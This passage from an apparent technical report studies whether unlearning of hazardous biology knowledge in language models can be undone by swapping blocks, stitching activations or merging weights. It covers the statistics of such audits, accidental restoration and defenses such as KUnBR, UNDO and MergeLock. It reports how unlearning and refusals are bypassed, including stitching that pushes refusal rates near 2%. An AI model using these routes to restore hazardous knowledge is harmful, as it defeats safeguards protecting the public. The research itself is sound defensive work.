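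$$\sigma_r\approx\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{hybrid}}^2+(1-r)^2\sigma_{\text{unlearned}}^2+r^2\sigma_{\text{original}}^2}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

The table shows what this means for the same accuracies with 100 and with 1,273 questions.

| Quantity | Margin with 100 questions | Margin with 1,273 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 65% | ±9.3 points | ±2.6 points |
| Recovery fraction of 0.94 (block 6) | ±0.37 | ±0.10 |
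| Recovery fraction of 0.48 (block 8) | ±0.34 | ±0.09 |

Block 6 clearly restores more hazardous knowledge than block 8 when the test has 1,273 questions, but with 100 questions the two intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance.

The recovery fraction's margin of error depends on how many points of accuracy unlearning removed, as well as on the number of questions. SimNPO removed only 19 points, so the recovery fraction of 0.47 for its best single block has a margin of about 0.18 even with all 1,273 questions. When unlearning has removed only a few points, the audit should report accuracies instead of the fraction.

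The recovery fraction can also be misleadingly high when the unlearned model scores below chance. Suppose unlearning taught a model to always pick a wrong letter, so it scores 0%. If the original scored 65%, a hybrid that guesses at random and scores 25% has a recovery fraction of 0.38, although it may know nothing. Using 25% as the baseline whenever the unlearned model scores lower avoids this.

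### Comparing hybrids on the same questions

The margins above are calculated as if each score came from a separate set of questions. In an audit, every model answers the same questions, which allows a more precise comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using the difference between two models' scores on each question instead of the difference between their averages.

Suppose the original model alone is right on 76 of the 1,273 questions, a hybrid alone is right on 51, and both are right or both wrong on the rest. The original leads by 25 questions, or 2.0 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 points, so the lead could be chance. The paired margin depends only on the 127 questions that exactly one model gets right. It is 1.7 points, so the original is probably slightly more accurate.

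The bootstrap is the simplest way to use the pairing for the recovery fraction. The auditor draws 1,273 questions at random from the set, with repeats allowed, recalculates all three accuracies and the fraction, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting fractions gives the interval. Rewordings of the same question are not independent evidence, so if the test contains them, each draw should take all of them together, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends.

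That paper also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to the WMDP scores, the correct margin would be between 4.3 and 6.5 points instead of 2.6. Two hybrids that scored 63% and 60% could not be distinguished without a paired comparison, and even the 16-point gap between restoring block 6 and restoring block 8 would be less certain.

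### Correcting for the best of many hybrids

An audit that builds 248 hybrids and reports the best one will usually report some recovery, even if none occurred. Suppose restoring a block had no effect and each of the 32 single-block hybrids had a true accuracy of 30%. The best of the 32 scores would be about two standard errors too high on average. With 100 questions, that is 9.5 points, which would appear as a recovery fraction of 0.27 in the RMU model. With 1,273 questions, it is 2.7 points, or 0.08. The real bias would be somewhat smaller, because the hybrids answer the same questions and their scores therefore tend to be too high or too low together.

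The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 248 hybrids, the usual 5% becomes 0.02%, and the margin grows from 1.96 to 3.72 standard errors. At an accuracy of around 65%, this margin is 5.0 percentage points with 1,273 questions and 17.7 with 100. SimNPO's best single block still passes, because its gain of nine points is about 4.6 standard errors even without pairing.

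Such corrections change conclusions in practice. In a public ranking of nine language models by MMLU score, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors were not statistically significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired comparisons to any number of models, which suits an audit with hundreds of hybrids. It recommends combining pairing with a correction for multiple comparisons.

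A developer can also avoid the correction by splitting the questions, using one half to choose the best hybrid and the other half to measure it. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the second score is unbiased. However, the margin of error is wider, about 3.7 points with half of the WMDP biology questions.

Showing that no hybrid recovers the knowledge takes a different test, because a test with too few questions can miss a real gain. The developer should decide beforehand how much recovery would matter, for example 5 points, and rule out recovery that large only if the whole confidence interval for the gain lies below that limit.

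Suppose a hybrid scores one point above the unlearned model, and the two differ on 10% of the questions. With 1,273 questions, the interval runs from −0.7 to 2.7 points, so the hybrid passes. With 100 questions, it runs from −5.2 to 7.2 points, and the test is inconclusive. The claim that every hybrid stays below the limit needs no correction for the number of hybrids tested, because the claim fails if any one of them fails.

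### What multiple choice misses

A hybrid can choose the right letter without being able to explain the answer or use it. A similar gap appeared in two unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one made with RMU and the other with a variant called ILU-RMU. Removing one direction from their activations raised WMDP biology accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9% for the RMU model and from 34.3% to 57.9% for the ILU-RMU model. But when the models wrote out their reasoning on questions where the removal had changed the answer, the reasoning supported the right choice for only 40% and 47% of the recovered answers, respectively. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted the choice, was incoherent or gave no support for it.

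As a baseline, on questions that the same models answered correctly both before and after the change, the reasoning supported the answer in 63% and 60% of cases. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the unlearned models themselves. The recovered answers were less well supported than this baseline, but not by as much as 40% suggests. The samples were small, and the change removed a direction rather than swapping blocks. Hybrids may write more coherently, since their original blocks could repair the incoherence as well as restore the knowledge.

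A model unlearned with NPO showed a more extreme gap. Removing a direction raised its accuracy from 26.6% to 56.4%, but its free text stayed incoherent whatever the question. By accuracy alone, the recovery fraction would be 0.64.

Multiple-choice tests can also underestimate what a model knows. A model may describe the right answer correctly but choose the wrong letter, because unlearning disrupted the last step of matching the answer to its letter. An audit should therefore also have hybrids write free text, and record how much of it is coherent.

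Open-ended tests on hazardous topics would require the auditor to have the hazardous answers and would produce more of them. Testing on invented or harmless facts avoids both problems. A developer can train a model on facts about invented authors, or choose a harmless topic the model can already answer questions about, such as Australian geography, then remove that knowledge with the same unlearning method and build the same hybrids.

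Chen and colleagues use a measure of this kind, called extraction strength. It gives the model the question and the first $k$ tokens of the answer, and looks for the smallest $k$ at which the model completes the rest word for word:

$$\text{extraction strength}=1-\frac{k}{\text{number of tokens in the answer}}$$

If a model needs the first seven tokens of a ten-token answer before it can complete the rest, its extraction strength is 0.3. Models that had never seen the invented authors still scored about 0.06, because the ends of some sentences are easy to guess. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring only the tokens that carry the fact, such as a name or a place.

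If another language model grades the free text, the audit also has to check the grader. Sharma and Trivedi had a second model label a sample of their responses, and the two graders agreed on 93% of the 75 that both labeled. They also left out any layer at which fewer than 20 of 100 responses were coherent, because a percentage based on so few responses is unreliable.

A test with invented facts shows only whether recombination can undo an unlearning method's removal of briefly trained facts. Knowledge that a model absorbed over months of pretraining may be spread more widely and be harder to remove. The audit therefore needs both WMDP accuracy, to test the model in question, and open-ended questions on harmless facts, to test the method.

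### What each result permits

The table assumes that the null test came out as expected and that the margins allow for the number of hybrids.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Every hybrid stays below the limit set in advance, and general ability is intact | The tested recombinations don't restore measurable knowledge. Other combinations, or further training, still might. |
| Forget-set accuracy is at chance, and general ability has collapsed | The parts don't work together. The result doesn't show whether the knowledge remains. |
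| Forget-set accuracy and general ability rise together | At least part of the gain is general repair. |
| Forget-set accuracy rises, general ability is flat, and random changes of equal size do nothing | Recombination restores accuracy on the removed topic. The source of the answers is still open. |
| Random changes of equal size also restore accuracy | The unlearned model kept some of the knowledge, and its suppression is fragile. |
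| A receiver that never learned the material gains as much from the same blocks | The original blocks are enough to explain the recovery. |
| The unlearned receiver gains clearly more than the one that never learned the material | The unlearned model kept some of the knowledge. |
| Only large windows of original blocks restore accuracy | The effect of unlearning is spread over many blocks. The knowledge may still be present. |
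| An average restores accuracy only when little of the edit is left | The removal tolerates some dilution, up to the measured share. |
| The best hybrid's gain disappears on new questions | The gain came from picking the luckiest hybrid. |
| Accuracy rises, but the written answers are incoherent or contradict the chosen letter | The hybrid selects more right answers. The result doesn't show that it can use the knowledge. |

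## Who could end up with a restored model unknowingly, and how much risk it adds

A developer who tests every merged model on the forget set will probably notice if removed knowledge comes back, but someone who merges models without such tests may not. The change is easy to miss if the model's general benchmark scores stay about the same, its text stays fluent, and its description gives no sign that the removal has failed.

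Researchers have only partly measured whether someone could end up with a restored model unknowingly. Sharma and Trivedi found that stitching restored biology accuracy while MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat, but they used only 60 MMLU questions. For block swaps, which produce ordinary model files that people can share, they reported only biology accuracy. They scored the hybrids by the probabilities of the answer letters rather than by generated text, so the hybrids' fluency is unknown. None of the studies discussed here looked at how people describe such models when they share them.

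Someone who tests the model on a different hazardous subject can also miss the change. When Sharma and Trivedi added the average difference that restored most of the RMU model's lost biology accuracy, the model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions rose only from 31.3% to 36.1%.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured an easy-to-miss loss from ordinary merging, though it affected a safety property other than unlearning. They mixed the base version of Google's Gemma-3-12B, which has had only pretraining, with its instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow requests and behave safely. The table shows the results when the base version made up a tenth of the mix.

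| Test | Instruction-tuned model | With 10% of the base mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 77.1% | 76.2% |
| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 63.3% | 62.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH, level 5) | 55.8% | 55.1% |
| Harder version of MMLU (MMLU-Pro) | 39.8% | 41.4% |
| Avoiding toxic language (ToxiGen) | 86.4 | 58.2 |

The four general scores changed by less than two points, while the safety score fell by 28. A developer who ran only the general tests would have considered this merge a success.

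### Who holds which weights

How much a restored model adds depends on what its user could have obtained otherwise. Suppose a hybrid scores 63% on the biology questions. Someone who can download the original, which scores 65%, gains nothing from it. Someone who would otherwise have only the RMU model, at 30%, gains 33 points. In general,

$$\text{added accuracy} = A_{\text{hybrid}} - \max\big(A_{\text{unlearned}},\, A_{\text{best alternative}}\big)$$

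where the best alternative is the most knowledgeable other model that the same person can use, and a result below zero counts as zero. Accuracy is only a stand-in for risk, but the formula makes the right comparison.

| Situation | Who can build a hybrid | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The original and the unlearned model are both public | Anyone | Almost nothing for someone who wants the knowledge |
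| Only the unlearned model is public | The developer | Nothing for outsiders, unless the original leaks |
| The original is private, but a relative fine-tuned from it is public | Anyone, with the relative as donor | Usually little, because the relative has the knowledge too |
| The developer holds both and merges checkpoints internally | The developer | Up to 33 points in the example, for everyone who uses the result |

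Zephyr-7B is in the first situation. In the second, keeping the original private prevents recombination but not every kind of recovery. Sharma and Trivedi brought the RMU model back to 48.9% using a direction computed from that model alone. If the original leaks, the leak is a larger problem than recombination because the leaked model still has the hazardous knowledge.

The internal merge adds the most risk, because outsiders had no other source. It is also a plausible mistake, since *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes merging as a mainstream part of language model development. Suppose one team at a company removes hazardous biology from an assistant while another team trains a programming model from the older checkpoint. The company then averages the two models, which dilutes the unlearning edit. It repeats only its general tests and publishes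 the WMDP score that the first team measured before the merge. The company could prevent this by running WMDP again on the final model, and it has every checkpoint it needs to trace the cause.

### Why a public original limits the risk

Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds little risk. They call the public base model the "Safety Floor" and reason that, since anyone can already download it, merging it with another model exposes the public to no new danger. Sharma and Trivedi similarly defend publishing their method on the grounds that they recovered only knowledge already in a public checkpoint.

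This argument is hard to fault when the misuse is deliberate. Someone looking for hazardous knowledge has no reason to start from an unlearned model, because downloading the original takes less work than building a hybrid, and the original usually answers at least as well.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether merging two models can bring out knowledge that is not evident in either model alone. They merged the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, and did the same for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In each case they shifted the mix in steps from base to instruction-tuned and measured WMDP accuracy at each step.

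| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| 30% | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 58.8% | 62.1% |
| 70% | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| 100% | 56.4% | 58.4% |

None of the models at the ends of the two paths had gone through unlearning, so there was no removed knowledge to restore. The nearly flat scores don't show what would happen on a path that starts at an unlearned model, where accuracy could rise much more (about 35 points for RMU on the biology questions). But the argument about the public base would hold even if accuracy rose steeply, as long as it stopped near the base model's level.

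Hu and colleagues go slightly too far when they write that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe" as the base. All nine Gemma merges scored higher on WMDP than both parents, beating the base by up to 2.6 points. If the test used all 3,668 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the largest gains are probably real. They likely come from general improvement, because the Gemma merges also reached 44.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 42.4% for the base and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. The nine Qwen merges also did slightly worse than the Qwen base on ToxiGen. A merge's risk is therefore roughly limited to that of the public original, but can slightly exceed it.

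### Accidental merges

People could restore hazardous knowledge unintentionally, because there are innocent reasons to build the kind of hybrid model that does this. For example, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, joined the lower layers of an instruction-tuned model to the upper layers of its base model to get more varied stories, dialogues, summaries and translations without any training. At almost every joining point, the hybrid's outputs varied more in meaning than the instruction-tuned model's did.

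They used no unlearned models, but the block swaps in Zephyr show what their recipe would do to one. Suppose a user takes the lower blocks from the RMU model and the rest from the original:

| Blocks from the RMU model | WMDP biology accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1–5, or fewer | 65% |
| 1–6 | 64–66% |
| 1–7 | 47% |
| 1–8, or more | 30% |

The user would choose the joining point for the quality of the stories, and that choice would also decide whether the hazardous knowledge returns. In Sumita and colleagues' tests, the joining points that produced more varied wording than either parent model were mostly in the lower or middle part of the network.

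Users can also end up with the hazardous knowledge unknowingly by loading an adapter, a small file of weight changes, onto the wrong base model. Suppose someone fine-tunes an unlearned model to write better French and shares only the adapter. A user who adds it to the original model, from before unlearning, gets better French from a model that still has the hazardous knowledge. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) treats this mistake as a common enough risk to check for before merging.

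How often such accidents happen depends first on how many people merge models. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, listed 3,265,679 models on November 23, 2026, 441,895 of them tagged as text generators (*Spanner*, 2026). *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of merges on public hubs in the tens of thousands. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and reports that merges were much rarer than other kinds of derived model.

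Merges matter more among language models than their overall number suggests. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among image models. Merged language models also had 30% more influence, measured by downloads of their descendants, than unmerged models with the same parent. Horwitz and colleagues don't claim that merging caused this, since people may merge the most promising models.

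These counts don't measure how many merges have an unlearned parent. The number is probably small, because most fine-tuned models don't involve unlearning. Every restoration described here took place in researchers' own experiments. This is weak evidence about how often it happens elsewhere, because people would notice an accidental restoration only if they tested for it.

If the original model is public, an accidental hybrid gives a malicious user nothing they couldn't get by downloading the original. But it is a problem for people who wanted the hazardous knowledge removed, such as a company that chose an unlearned model for its customers.

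### Hybrids that keep the "unlearned" label

A second reply is that a hybrid may still be described as unlearned after the hazardous knowledge has returned. Suppose a school installs a merged model because its documentation lists it as unlearned, and so doesn't filter hazardous requests. The school's added risk should be measured against a model that really lost the knowledge, so the mistake can still cause harm even though the original model is public.

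This could happen unnoticed because hubs record ancestry poorly. On Hugging Face, a model's documentation is mainly its *model card*, a page that the uploader writes. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined over 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no card or one without useful information about the model's origin. After reading 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the rest named the immediate parent, so at most about a fifth of all models had a card that did. Many of the remaining informative cards named only the first ancestor of the family, which doesn't distinguish an original from its unlearned version because both have the same one.

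Horwitz and colleagues reported that under 30% of models specified a parent in 2025. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face neither requires nor verifies this entry, so uploaders can also get it wrong. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that versions and ancestry are not tracked consistently. If a developer replaces a model with its unlearned version under the same name, the name alone won't show which one went into a merge.

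Documentation also gets thinner from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated. The license also changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, most often toward fewer restrictions and sometimes in apparent conflict with the parent's terms.

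These figures support the claim that a user often can't tell what went into a merge. They are weaker evidence that merges are falsely labeled "unlearned", because thin documentation may omit that label too, and a merge without it creates no false confidence. None of these studies counted how often safety claims carry over from a parent model to models derived from it. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends documenting merged checkpoints, and in this case the most useful entry would be a new WMDP score.

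Weights can also reveal what a card leaves out. Bin Adil and Aamir sample a small part of a model's weights and look for the mixture of known models that fits them best. For a merge of an original and its unlearned version, the calculation comes down to

$$y - x_o \approx \alpha\,(x_u - x_o)$$

where $y$, $x_o$ and $x_u$ are the same sampled weights in the merge, the original and the unlearned model. The fitted $\alpha$ is the share of the unlearning edit that remains. On one merge with a published recipe, the method recovered the mixing weights to within 0.011. It can also fit each layer separately, so it should reveal a block swap as an $\alpha$ of 0 in the restored blocks and 1 in the others.

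Bin Adil and Aamir did not test unlearned models. Their reference collection contains 37 foundation models, so someone would first have to add the unlearned checkpoint to it. A single similarity score for the whole model would help little with RMU, which leaves 29 of Zephyr's 32 blocks unchanged.

### Users who never chose the original

Most people who use a hosted model never see its weights. If the operator has merged knowledge back in, someone who would never have searched for the original model can get hazardous answers by asking. This adds some risk even when the original is public, because asking a hosted model a question doesn't require the equipment and some skill that running a 7-billion-parameter model does.

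The difference is one of convenience, though, and it shrinks once anyone hosts the original too. It would matter most for a person with a passing harmful interest and little patience. WMDP scores can't measure how many such people there are, or how often a few correct facts would take them any further. But when the original is private, the hosted hybrid may be the only way to reach the knowledge.

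### Releases whose relatives still circulate

The last reply concerns developers who rely on unlearning to make a release safe when a related model that still has the hazardous knowledge is already public. Suppose a developer publishes a model, later trains it to reason better, removes its knowledge of hazardous biology and publishes the result. The public can still get that knowledge from the older model, so unlearning the newer one doesn't make it unavailable. By the formula above, a hybrid of the two adds no risk if it scores no higher on WMDP than the older model.

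WMDP accuracy may be the wrong measure here, because a model can know the facts and still be unable to put them together. A hybrid could combine the older model's facts with the newer model's reasoning, making it more useful to an attacker than either one. Hu and colleagues' merges show that knowledge and skill can coexist. The Gemma merge with 10% of the base scored 58.3% on WMDP and followed 76.2% of instructions, while the base alone followed 19.4%. But their instruction-tuned model had never lost its knowledge, so the merge didn't have to restore any.

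An attacker could also use the two models side by side, asking the older one for facts and giving them to the newer one to reason about. If that works as well as a hybrid, merging still gives the attacker no extra help. It may not work with RMU, because hazardous facts supplied by the user would probably trigger the noise too. Researchers could test this safely by removing a harmless subject from the stronger of two related models, then comparing the hybrid with using the two models side by side on problems that require both the removed facts and several steps of reasoning.

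If the hybrid clearly outperforms the older model, the risk is no longer limited to what the older model already poses. Withdrawing the older model wouldn't solve the problem, because people will have kept copies. The developer would have to keep the newer weights private or release them in a form that resists merging.

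## How to make removal survive recombination

No change to an unlearned model can stop a hybrid made mostly of original blocks from regaining the removed knowledge. Whoever builds the hybrid decides how many unlearned blocks to keep, and keeping none gives the original model. A developer could try to build one unlearned block that disables any model containing it, but replacing that block would undo the protection. A defense can only increase the number of original blocks needed for recovery, or make the two models' parts incompatible so that most hybrids fail at everything.

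Replacing an unlearned model's blocks with the original ones, one after another, must eventually restore the lost accuracy. A defense can only increase the number of original blocks this takes. For RMU in Zephyr-7B, one was enough. If recovery took 28 of the 32 blocks, few accidental hybrids would contain enough of them to restore the knowledge.

### Training the later blocks to resist

Sharma and Trivedi argue that an unlearned model is unreliable unless it has an explicit mechanism for withholding the knowledge when its activations already contain part of it. They tried to train such a mechanism for refusals. They stitched the base model's activations into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 10, for a harmful prompt and the first ten tokens of the response. Then they removed the stitch and trained the model to continue with "Wait, I shouldn't help with this" and a refusal. They did the same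 for Llama-2-7B-chat at layer 19, and tested both models on 312 new harmful prompts.

| Model | Refusals, first ten tokens stitched | Refusals, whole response stitched |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, no extra training | 54.8% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1, ordinary refusal training | 60.6% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1, trained against stitching | 95.4% | 65.1% |
| Llama-2, no extra training | 85.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama-2, trained against stitching | 99.3% | 3.1% |

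The right-hand column matters more for hybrids, because stitching every position is the same as swapping in the donor's lower blocks. The training teaches a model to recover after the stitch ends, which never happens in a hybrid.

Another method, targeted latent adversarial training, teaches a model to refuse while an adversary disturbs its activations. When the whole response was stitched, the method raised refusals to 97.9% in Llama-3.1 but only to 2.8% in Llama-2. It also made Llama-3.1 much less useful, as the model answered 36.8% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 87.6%.

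Sharma and Trivedi did not try these methods on unlearned models. Training a model to recover later in its response would not help on WMDP, where the answer is a single letter.

### Deeper removal with KUnBR

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* presents KUnBR, a method meant to remove knowledge from more of the network. It is based on the idea that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers", which suppress the answer before it reaches the output. The forget loss then does little to change the other layers, so the knowledge stays in them.

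KUnBR begins with ordinary unlearning by gradient difference on all the weights. It then estimates how much of the forget set each block holds by measuring how strongly the loss on the forget set depends on that block's weights:

$$K_l=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\Big[\big\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}\big(-\log p(y|x;\theta)\big)\big\rVert_1\Big],\qquad K_l^{\text{norm}}=\frac{K_l}{\sum_{i=1}^{H}K_i}$$

Here $\theta_l$ stands for the weights of block $l$, $H$ is the number of blocks, and the double bars add up the absolute values of the gradient. The method divides the network into groups of $N$ neighboring blocks and adds up the shares in each group $m$:

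$$K_{\text{group},m}=\sum_{i=(m-1)N+1}^{mN}K_i^{\text{norm}}$$

KUnBR selects the groups of blocks with the highest total share of the gradient, leaving out any that contain the last two blocks. For example, suppose a model has six blocks with gradients of size 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 5. Their shares are 5%, 10%, 20%, 15%, 25% and 25%, so groups of two have totals of 15%, 35% and 50%. KUnBR skips the last group and picks the middle one.

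A large gradient shows that changing a block would change the answer, but the block doesn't necessarily store the answer. The last two blocks, for example, may have large gradients only because they produce the output.

Next, KUnBR puts one selected group from the unlearned model into the original model, freezes the original blocks and trains only the inserted group to forget. The original blocks have no cover layers, so the training signal reaches the group in full. KUnBR then returns the group to the unlearned model and repeats the process with the next one.

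The researchers tested the result by retraining the model on one part of the forget set and asking it about another. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a version of WMDP without duplicate questions, on which the original model scored 65.6%.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.9% |
| Gradient difference | 30.5% | 62.4% |
| NPO | 35.6% | 58.4% |
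| Training on random wrong answers | 26.2% | 52.2% |
| KUnBR without the warm-up | 29.9% | 56.6% |
| KUnBR | 29.2% | 38.8% |

Without reinsertion, KUnBR is just gradient difference, so reinsertion accounts for the improvement from 62.4% to 38.8%. The advantage was smaller in Zephyr-7B, where KUnBR reached 42.7% after retraining and the next best method reached 47.8%.

These results concern relearning, and the researchers did not test splicing. But KUnBR puts one unlearned group of layers into the original model and trains that hybrid to fail on the forget set. RMU's blocks don't have this effect, since inserting a single one does the original model no measurable harm.

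If every selected KUnBR group could suppress the knowledge by itself, someone would have to disable all of them to restore it. With four selected groups of four blocks, that would require swapping in between four and 16 original blocks, depending on how many swaps it takes to disable each group. This prediction could hold even if each group has only learned to act as a new cover layer.

The same idea could cover other hybrids. During unlearning, a developer could draw a random mixing number $t_k$ for each block, build the resulting hybrid, and train it to fail on the forget set. The developer would have to leave out hybrids very close to the original, because no edit can make those fail.

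### Distilling into new weights

KUnBR still starts from the original model's weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that this can leave knowledge easy to relearn even when the outputs show no sign of it. The researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two student models to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

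Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as the oracle. When Lee, Foote and colleagues trained them on Korean again, the student that had started from the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the oracle. The students' outputs had nearly matched, so the difference must have come from their weights.

In practice a developer has no oracle, but can train a new model to copy the outputs of an unlearned one. This is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The new model learns from the unlearned model's outputs, so it mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that the unlearned model still stores but no longer shows in those outputs.

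Distilling into random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which starts the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_u+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0$ the student is the unlearned model, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is entirely random. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more compute. For removing Korean, $\alpha=0.2$ helped noticeably, while removing multiplication and division from an arithmetic model required an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55.

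At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. On WMDP, Lee, Foote and colleagues tested a much weaker version on Google's Gemma-2-2B, with $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise. It slowed relearning of biology and cybersecurity, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. They suspect the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

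They did not test block swaps or merging. A student that starts from random weights should be hard to splice with the original, because its neurons will probably end up in a different order. A trained connector or permutation matching might overcome this. Even then, if the student lacks the knowledge, the hybrid could answer hazardous questions only by drawing on the original blocks.

The version tested on WMDP is probably much easier to splice. It shrinks every weight by a quarter, which preserves the weights' signs and proportions, so the student begins with nearly the same internal representations as the unlearned model. The UNDO settings that need the least compute may therefore protect least against recombination.

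*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that resistance to relearning and incompatibility with the original model occur together. In image classifiers, accuracy on forgotten examples rose from about 50% to nearly 100% after further training on the retain set alone. Models that resisted this recovery tended to have weights far from the original model's and to lack linear mode connectivity with that model. However, the random noise in the FRAG experiments showed that distance alone is a poor guide for language models.

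### Weights that resist merging

Some developers want to stop others from merging their models without permission, so researchers have designed *unmergeable* models, which work normally alone but fail when merged. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called MergeLock, which changes a model's weights without changing its outputs.

MergeLock uses a property of attention. Each attention head computes a query for one token and a key for another, and multiplies them to decide how much the first token should draw on the second. Write $X$ for the inputs and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the query and key weights. For any invertible matrix $A$,

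$$(XW_Q)(XW_K)^\top=(XW_QA)\big(XW_KA^{-\top}\big)^\top$$

so $A$ cancels out. Suppose a head has one query weight of 2 and one key weight of 3, whose product is 6. A protected copy might have weights of 20 and 0.3, which also give 6. Averaging the two copies gives weights of 11 and 1.65, whose product is about 18, so the merged head no longer works properly. MergeLock applies different random matrices to every head, and does the same with the weights that carry information out of it.

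Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for eight image classification tasks, protected one model at a time and merged it with each of the others by task arithmetic. They compared MergeLock with PaRaMS, an earlier method that reorders MLP neurons and rescales attention weights. They also tried to align the models' weights before merging. The table shows the average accuracy of the merged models.

| Protection | Scene model protected | Handwritten-digit model protected |
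|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 90.8% |
| PaRaMS | 5.9% | 10.8% |
| PaRaMS, after alignment | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| MergeLock | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| MergeLock, after alignment | 5.4% | 22.5% |

Alignment almost completely undid PaRaMS and had much less effect on MergeLock. Even so, one pair of digit classifiers protected by MergeLock recovered to 60.8%, compared with 96.1% without protection. The alignment test allowed only rotations, so broader corrections might recover more.

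MergeLock would not stop a block swap or a stitch. Its changes cancel within each attention head, so every block still reads and writes the same residual stream. If block 6 were swapped, an RMU model protected with MergeLock would give exactly the same answers as an unprotected one. To disrupt swaps as well, a developer would have to change the coordinates of the residual stream, which Wang and colleagues did not try.

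Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, build the protection into training instead. Their method, TRAP², trains a weight change $\Delta$ that works at full strength and fails at other strengths:

$$J(\Delta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta_o+\Delta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[w(s)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_o+s\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the model's task, $s$ is a randomly chosen strength other than 1, $w(s)$ weights each strength, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Training minimizes $J$, so it lowers the loss at full strength and raises it elsewhere. Averaging $N$ models reduces each model's change to a strength of $1/N$, and a protected model fails at that strength.

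On eight image tasks, CLIP adapters trained this way averaged 88.1% accuracy, the same as ordinary adapters. When Jang, Kim and colleagues used task arithmetic to merge one protected adapter with seven unprotected ones, average accuracy was 23.1%, compared with 48.3% when all eight were unprotected. CLIP without any adapter scored 42.5%. Protected adapters that taught Llama-3.1-8B to solve math problems also failed when merged with others. Further training on the image tasks raised the accuracy of a protected merge to 45.5%, compared with 56.9% for an unprotected one.

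*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) reports a similar pattern for another method, MergeGuard. Protected image classifiers kept almost all of their accuracy when used alone but lost much of it when merged.

None of these experiments used an unlearned model. If a developer trained an unlearning edit with TRAP², a merge that kept half of the edit might fail at everything, including hazardous questions. But a model's outputs change only slightly when its weights change slightly. A merge that kept a small enough share of the edit would therefore behave like the pre-unlearning model, no matter how the developer trained the edit.

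### Whether incompatibility lasts

Incompatibility keeps a splice from recovering knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge from the model. MergeLock is reversible by design, and Wang and colleagues suggest giving authorized users the matrices that undo it. People without those matrices may still have an unprotected related model to compare with. *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (2026) studies attackers who use the public pretrained model to make a protected one mergeable again. Protection that depends on nobody finding the right transformation could weaken as methods for aligning models improve.

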